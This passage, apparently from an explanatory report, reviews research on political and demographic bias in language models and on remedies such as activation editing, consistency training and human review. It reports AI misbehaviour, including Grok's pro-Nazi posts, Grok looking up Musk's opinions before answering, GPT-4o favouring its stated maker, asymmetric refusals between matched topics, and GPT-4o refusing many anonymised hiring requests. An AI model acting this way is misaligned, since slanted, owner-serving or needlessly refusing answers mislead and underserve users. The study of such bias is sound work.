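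Training then exaggerates the majority's preference. In the standard mathematical account, it multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model used to write A and B equally often. After training with the evenly split panel, it will write A 88% of the time. With the mostly liberal panel, it will write A practically every time, although 30% of the raters preferred B. Real training may stop well short of this, but it can still turn a narrow majority among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

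Different groups rate answers differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers trained separate models on each group's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings improved by 3.4 points more than those trained on men's.

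How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's rating. These results don't measure policy advice, so they can't show how much a different panel of raters would change an answer about health insurance.

Some ratings may not express an opinion. A rater who has never thought about health insurance still has to choose an answer, and might pick the longer or more confident one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

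Companies also need to decide what they want from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that raters can apply the company's own judgement, provide evidence, or exercise authority. A rater who checks a cost estimate for Medicare for All provides evidence, and should know some economics. Raters who decide whether a model should endorse the plan are exercising authority, so they need some claim to represent the people the model advises.

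### Rewarding truth alone

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models lean left because of their raters' politics or because accurate answers happen to sound left-wing. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, they used 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

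The researchers then trained 12 reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using material such as science questions and Wikipedia facts. They removed the little political content they found. Eleven of the 12 still favoured left-wing statements on average. The table shows which side scored higher on five topics, and by how much, based on the study's regression results. The two columns use different scales, so sizes can be compared only within a column.

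| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth only |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Left, 1.37 | Left, 0.07 |
| Labour unions | Left, 0.67 | Left, 0.23 |
| Healthcare | Left, 0.54 | Right, 0.02 |
| Death penalty | Left, 0.48 | Right, 0.15 |
| Taxation | Right, 0.13 | Right, 0.03 |

On healthcare, the models trained on truth had almost no preference, while those trained on human preferences clearly favoured the left. Training for accuracy therefore doesn't seem to explain the lean on questions like Medicare for All. The models trained on truth also leaned further left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, than on climate change, where the science is strong. This fits poorly with Hagendorff's argument that honest models lean left because the evidence supports left-wing views. If that were the main cause, these models should have leaned furthest left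 on climate change.

Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause. Differences in writing style might explain the result for one of their four sets of facts, but not for the others. Pretraining is another possible cause. Developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the pretrained models' biases carry over.

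Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. The models matched Southerners with little formal education best, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had found that chatbots' answers were closest to those of educated liberals. Yang's method may explain some of the difference. It compared the whole spread of answers, so a reward model that gives every option a similar score will match any group whose members disagree with each other. The close match with Southerners could therefore come from weak preferences rather than a leaning towards Southern views.

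### The rules that raters follow

Raters usually follow written instructions, so a company can change the ratings without replacing the raters. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* reports that Business Insider obtained xAI's instructions for the people who rate Grok's answers. In them, xAI told raters to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them that Grok should not impose an opinion on users, but should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. A rater judging a balanced answer about Medicare for All must therefore decide whether both sides have merit, and a socialist and a libertarian might well disagree.

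Apple has faced a similar accusation from the other direction. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* describes Politico's claim that Apple changed its AI guidelines on diversity programmes, vaccines, elections and Donald Trump after he won the presidency. According to AppleInsider, about 200 people at a subcontractor in Barcelona use the guidelines, which Apple updated in March 2025. Apple and the subcontractor deny any change of policy. Comparing the model's answers before and after the update would provide better evidence than either side has offered.

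A company can also write rules for how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic as a "constitution". *AI Transparency*, from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, criticises most companies for not publishing such rules. It adds that even the published documents lack the detail needed to check whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

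The same paper claims that executives deliberately bias their models. Its evidence is an exchange in April 2025, after critics accused Trump's team of using ChatGPT to calculate tariffs. The investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias the model towards "better policies". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked him for the "feature request" and said the company would do it. The exchange reads like a joke, and it doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything.

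### Grok's changing instructions

The clearest cases of direct steering involve Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. When Fortune later asked Grok whether Musk spreads disinformation, its answer was that he does amplify it. In May, Grok's replies began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its code.

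In July 2025, Grok's developers instructed it in its prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted pro-Nazi remarks, and the developers apologised. Snoswell thinks these instructions were probably a major cause. PolitiFact also points to Grok's training, which includes posts from X, Musk's social network. The prompt contained no instruction to praise Hitler, so a builder's instructions can have unintended effects.

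The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that nobody had instructed it to do so. According to the company, when users asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt. If this explanation is right, information about who made Grok was enough for its owner's views to influence its answers. Lehr and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which favoured whichever company they said had made it.

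Musk's influence has not made Grok reliably conservative, since some audits place it on the left and others, such as *PoliticsBench* (2026), do not.

### What Chinese law requires

In China, the government sets some of the goals. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies test for this with two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The second set has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't comply by making its model refuse every political question.

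Snoswell notes that DeepSeek censors discussion of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989. The rules probably explain refusals like this. It is less certain that they explain a favourable answer about the Communist Party, because state media in the training text would also push a model towards one.

### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from different regions by asking them to describe 3,991 political figures instead of asking about policies. They questioned each model in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study has since been published in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

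The requests, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", gave no hint that politics was the subject. The same model then read its description in a new conversation and rated what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers labelled the people using a set of 61 political tags, such as support for human rights or hostility to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

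The judgements varied with the language of the question. Models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, minorities and the environment when asked in English, French or Spanish, and to critics of the West when asked in Russian.

The models' assessments of political figures also varied with the developer's region, much as they did with language. Western models favoured advocates of human rights and equality, while Chinese models were harsher on China's critics. The gap was widest when both region and language differed. Compared with Chinese models answering in Chinese, American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

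Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to supporters of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, the answers from Alibaba's Qwen appeared more international in outlook than those from Baidu's model.

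Buyl and colleagues argue that the regional differences must come partly from design choices, since they remain after allowing for the language of the question. But those choices need not be political. A Chinese company may collect more text from Chinese websites because its engineers know them better, and its model will then differ from an American one in every language. The researchers did not try to identify causes, because most companies had not revealed enough about how they built their models.

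The method also can't show whether the models differed in their descriptions or in how they rated them, because each model rated its own. A Chinese model and an American one could describe an activist in the same words but disagree about whether the words were flattering. To separate the effects of a builder's intentions from those of its data, researchers would need models with the same pretraining but different rules and ratings, or the company's internal documents.

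### Advice about international conflicts

A model that describes leaders differently might also judge their countries by different standards. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 invented scenarios about violations of international law, such as war crimes and acts of aggression. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that the attacker and target countries were swapped. The models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one of the countries.

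Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers on five measures, including loaded wording and the assignment of blame, and gave a total from 0 (no difference in treatment) to 15. Some difference is normal, since just rewording the first line of a prompt produced a score of about 2.5 on scenarios about rival countries. So the researchers compared countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with fictional countries and peaceful pairs, such as France and Germany. A second judge, GLM-4.7, repeated the scoring. The table shows how many points higher each model scored on countries in conflict or tension than on the others.

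| Model | Developer's region | Claude as judge | GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | United States | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Europe | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 2.12 | 2.17 |

All seven models were less even-handed about real rivals. Much of the gap for the Qwen models came from dismissing a scenario as false when one country was the attacker but not when the other was. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs about rival countries, while the models from other developers did so in at most 2.8%. The Qwen models were also less even-handed in pairs involving China than in their other pairs, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. MiniMax's model, which is also Chinese, showed no such increase, so the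 choices of Alibaba, Qwen's developer, may matter more than Chinese regulation.

When the answers favoured one side, they favoured Israel over Iran and South Korea over North Korea 89% of the time, Ukraine over Russia 86%, and the United States over China 76%. These figures combine all seven models, so they don't show whether each model favoured its developer's country. They also depend partly on the judge, Claude. In a smaller sample, the share favouring Israel over Iran fell from 87% to 64% when the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude.

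*Poli-Bias* tests legal analysis rather than advice on what a government should do. In 2025, Jensen and co-authors tested policy advice by giving seven models foreign policy scenarios written by experts. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Most of the models were American, so a bias towards the builder's country does not easily explain this difference. The models may have been repeating how writers usually describe American and British foreign policy.

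### Whether a slant changes people's choices

A slant matters more if people act on the advice. Luettgau and co-authors, cited by Ceron and colleagues, estimate that about 13% of eligible British voters may have used a chatbot to inform their choice. In their study, chatbots increased people's political knowledge about as much as web searches did.

Fisher and co-authors gave a model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, then had American participants discuss political decisions with it. In one task, the participants divided a city's budget between services such as welfare and public safety. People who used a slanted model moved towards its side, even when they supported the other party. Those who knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected.

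The slant in this experiment was deliberate, and probably stronger than most users encounter. In the Princeton study of the 2026 midterms, ChatGPT's memory of its users barely changed its answers on average. But a company could affect a close vote by giving millions of people the same slightly slanted answer about Medicare for All, without any one user noticing.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

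Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour. Developers may build in partisan judgements if users ask for them or can easily find out about them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to ask suppliers for documents about their models.

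The order's definition is one-sided because it names a dogma that conservatives oppose and none that liberals oppose. It also gives suppliers little guidance on Medicare for All, where the dispute is about the size of government. The order's disclosure option is easier to defend because a company can keep its model's values if it makes them public.

Companies have also written their own tests. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions whose wording ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then checks the answers for faults such as stating a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. That estimate covers all of ChatGPT's answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics, so it can be consistent with the left-wing slant that readers saw in the study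 by Westwood and colleagues.

Anthropic's test, published the following month, uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of Medicare for All and one for an essay against it. A neutral model should write both equally well. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The main grader was a Claude model, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not score highest. A model could pass this test and still recommend Medicare for All to everyone who asked for its opinion. Abboud and colleagues also object that such tests often miss subtle differences in wording and argument.

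People with different complaints about AI often agree that companies should disclose more. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to make the largest developers publish the values they intend their models to have and the results of bias tests, without the government deciding what those values should be. Snoswell, a critic of Musk, thinks every major AI system reflects its maker's worldview and that companies should be open about it. He gives xAI credit for publishing Grok's prompts.

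### The case against neutrality, and a reply

Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the study of political figures, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". A model can present several viewpoints, but its answer still has to emphasise some points over others. An answer about Medicare for All that begins with the uninsured will leave a different impression from one that begins with taxes. Buyl and colleagues warn that a government with the power to enforce neutrality could use that power against its opponents.

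De Bie would treat AI more like the press. Democracies protect newspapers' freedom and try to prevent monopolies, but don't require newspapers to be neutral. The comparison has limits, because newspaper readers often know a paper's politics and can see what its other readers see. A chatbot's answers are private, can change with the user, and come from one of a few companies.

The best reply to De Bie is that a model can break many specific rules of fair treatment even if nobody can define complete neutrality. It should give a Democrat and a Republican the same estimate of what Medicare for All would cost. If it will write a speech for the plan, it should write an equally good one against it. It should judge a military attack by the same standard whichever country carries it out. Researchers can test whether a model follows each of these rules without deciding where the political centre lies.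 A model that passed every test could still favour one side in what it mentioned first, but that would be much less of a danger to users than changing its facts or standards to suit one side.

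## What makes a model less partial?

Editing a model's internal workings has reduced hiring bias more reliably than telling the model to be fair. Extra training can make its political answers more balanced, but training against one bias sometimes worsens another. Human reviewers are a weak safeguard because they tend to follow a biased model's recommendations.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and sex. This worked well in early experiments with short, simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still works when the prompt is closer to what an employer would write. They gave models real résumés from IT workers, with the names changed, and tried four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed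 set of fairness principles.

With simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates to about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points, even though the prompt still included the instructions. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

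The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description that praised diversity and might have encouraged the models to favour some groups. Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the gap with Meta's description, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would struggle to predict which combination of details would cause a problem.

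Such an instruction also did little in an experiment in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under men's and women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and sex cut the gap to 0.14, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tried only one instruction, so a different wording might do better.

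Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, but this was inevitable because it made the two versions of each résumé identical. Real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Removing names can also cause practical problems. GPT-4o refused 42% of the Japanese requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

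### Editing the model's activations

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so that activations for men tend to lie further one way along it and activations for women further the other way. Karvonen and Marks neutralised the directions for race and sex in four steps:

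1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes, then averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided each number by how much it normally varies. They then scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave the direction, u.
3. They found where each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b, as neutral.
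4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation, v, to the neutral point along u.

The formula for the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose activations have only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the averages for White and Black candidates lie at 2 and 6, so b is 4. A token with activations (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 too far. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.2, 2.6), which lies at exactly 4. The edit leaves any information that doesn't lie along u unchanged, which should include most of what the model has read about the candidate's skills.

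The researchers applied this edit at every layer in four models with public weights. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked on the résumés with college affiliations, although the directions were derived from scenarios unrelated to colleges. It therefore seems to remove something more general than a reaction to particular names.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

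This edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the developers of GPT or Claude could make it, but an employer who uses those models over the internet can't. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on models from 2024 and 2025, and compared only Black with White candidates and men with women. Most of their prompts also lacked a job description.

An edit can change a model's behaviour without removing all the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits to the activations of Llama 2 7B, an older model, that were meant to switch a person's gender. After the simpler edits, a separate program could still recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time. A stronger method cut this to 63%, but also reduced recovery of the person's profession by 6.7 points. These edits pushed activations towards the other gender instead of a neutral midpoint,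 so the results don't show that the hiring edit would fail.

Even a perfect edit would leave proxies such as career breaks in place, just as deleting the race or sex column from a dataset does.

### Training for political consistency

Political bias can be hard to see in a single answer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term *covert political bias* for a model's unequal treatment of matching subjects from opposing political sides. The bias can appear in wording, emphasis, caveats or effort, even if the model states no political opinion. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to attack the religion and criticised certain laws and extremist movements instead.

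The researchers tested models on 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five wordings, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers on two measures:

- *Sentiment consistency* is higher when the two answers in a pair have similar tone and framing. The judge looked for 38 techniques, such as demanding stronger evidence from one side.
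- *Helpfulness consistency* is higher when the answers do what the user asked without refusing or hedging.

A model needs to score well on both sentiment and helpfulness. If it answered every request with the same cautious overview, it would score high on sentiment and low on helpfulness. If it wrote whatever propaganda the user wanted, the scores would be reversed.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
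|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 62% | 95% |

"Helpfulness consistency" is a misleading name, because the judge rated each answer separately and the researchers averaged the ratings. A model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50%, the same as a model that helped each side halfway. The score therefore measures average helpfulness on political requests, not whether a model helps both sides equally.

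The last two rows show the effect of the researchers' remedy, *political consistency training*, on a small model with public weights. The training used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad something on the left or right is, and the model earned more reward for more helpful answers. The other half were requests of the form "Tell me about [a controversial topic]." For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a subtly left-wing answer and a subtly right-wing one, and a judge placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them.

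On the second kind of prompt, the reward multiplied a score for balance by a score for helpfulness. A balanced and helpful answer earned 4 × 3 = 12 points. An equally helpful answer with a strong slant earned 3, a balanced answer that avoided the question earned 4, and a useless answer earned nothing. The model therefore couldn't earn much by avoiding the question.

Some of the improvement may have come from the test resembling the training, since both used the wording "Tell me how good" something is. The results on other tests are more convincing. On Anthropic's test of paired requests from opposing sides, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%. The training also made the model value lives more equally. The model had valued White lives above those of other races, and its exchange rates between lives had differed from equality by a factor of about 38 on average, which fell to about 3 after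 training.

A system prompt was much less effective. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website, the model mostly became more cautious. Sentiment consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but helpfulness consistency fell from 64% to 52%.

Equal treatment is fair only if both subjects deserve it, which is doubtful for some of the pairs. One pair matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. A model could lose marks for describing Fuentes more harshly, even though that may be accurate. The training has a similar weakness, because it defines balance as the midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's right-wing answers were milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint would be too far left. The researchers checked for this and found that Gemini nearly always produced clearly different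 answers in the requested directions, but they did not compare those answers with ones written by people.

### Having a person check the decision

Many employers rely on human review. The University of Washington (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Review only helps if reviewers notice and correct the tool's bias.

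Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 Americans who chose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview. Two were White, two belonged to one other race, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who left him out had to pick both men of one race and only one of the other.

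Participants first chose without help. In later rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI system with a chosen level of bias. The moderate levels came from tests of three real models. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | – | 49% |
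| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted strong bias only a little. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant largely ignored a strong bias that matched common stereotypes, but followed one that contradicted those stereotypes. They may have been alert only to the kind of bias they expected.

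The experiment probably exaggerates how readily a recruiter would follow bad advice. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and the participants were members of the public with little time and nothing at stake. The experiment doesn't show that people would hire a clearly worse candidate because a model recommended them. But real recruiters often choose between similar candidates.

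Taking an implicit association test on race and status before choosing seemed to make participants up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as a Black man for a high-status job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The analysis also combined all kinds of AI recommendation, so it doesn't show that people became more independent of the AI. If a model already favours Black candidates, as many recent ones do, a shift in the same direction would add to its bias.

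Writing for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve this problem. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by sex than those from AI matching alone, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. Both studies suggest that reviewers would do better to choose before they see the model's choice, although neither tested this directly.

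### Why fixing one gap can open another

Gao and colleagues suggested that post-training had overcorrected models that once favoured White names. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this more directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's race, sex and any disability. They could compare ten of the models before and after post-training. The table uses their estimates to show how much more or less often a model selected members of each group than equally qualified people outside it.

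| Group | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 3% more often | 13% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with White | 2% more often | 10% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 3% less often | 8% less often |

The earlier versions already slightly favoured women and Black candidates. Post-training clearly enlarged the gaps, but it didn't reverse a preference for men or White candidates. Qualifications had almost no effect on the earlier versions' choices, which were close to random, so the gaps were bound to be small. Post-training made each qualification count about three to five times as much. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly more, about fivefold, and the penalty for disability grew about two and a half times. Much of the change could therefore come from the models' choices becoming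 less random overall, with overcorrection adding to it.

The different result for disability may reflect what developers chose to train on. OLMo 3's safety training data had 34% fewer examples supporting equal standing for disabled people than similar examples about sex, and 40% fewer than those about race. This fits the results, but the researchers did not test whether changing the data would remove the penalty.

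Training against one bias can also make another worse. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models on questions about sex. In one question, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. If the text gives no relevant facts, the right answer is that nobody can tell. After training, average accuracy improved for most kinds of bias. But when the text didn't contain enough information, all three models got worse at questions about physical appearance, and results for sexual orientation and disability also declined, possibly because half of the training questions did contain enough information, so the models also learned to name a person.

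Remedies other than training can have such side effects too. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four remedies, including fairness instructions and edits to activations, on ten small models. Reducing a model's stereotypes about one attribute, such as race, often increased its stereotypes about another or made its language less coherent. A model doesn't store each attribute separately, so a change aimed at race can affect what it has learned about religion or jobs.

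A correction can also fail because the people change, as Amsterdam found when its reweighted welfare model met new applicants.

### What a buyer or regulator should test

A buyer should test the whole system with the prompt, job description, company details and selection rate it will use. Models that would have passed a test with Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts later showed gaps of 11 points. If people will review the recommendations, the test should include those reviewers and measure their final decisions. It should also cover groups that the supplier didn't try to protect, and check that the system still picks the better candidate.

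The test also needs enough cases. Suppose that changing the name changes the decision on 6% of CVs, as in the earlier paired-audit example. A buyer would need about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points, and about 4,700 for a gap of one point.

Bias tests should question a model in more than one way. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that measuring a model's bias in hiring takes several kinds of question. Wording also affects measurements of political bias. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% on sentiment consistency when asked to argue a point, but 18% when asked to "tell me how good" something is. For a system that gives advice, the tester should repeat each question as a conservative, a progressive and someone who reveals nothing, then check that the facts and standards in the answers stay the same. When a model compares two candidates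 or texts, the tester should show each pair in both orders.

All of this needs repeating after each update, because newer models aren't reliably fairer. GPT-5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 scored 43% and GPT-5.5 scored 57%, averaged over the two measures that Phan and colleagues used. Grok's score fell from 68% to 48% between versions 4.1 Fast and 4.3. A buyer can require notice before the supplier changes the model, and can keep some test cases secret so that the supplier can't train the model to pass them. A regulator that requires audits should make auditors record which version and settings they tested, and require a new audit when either changes.
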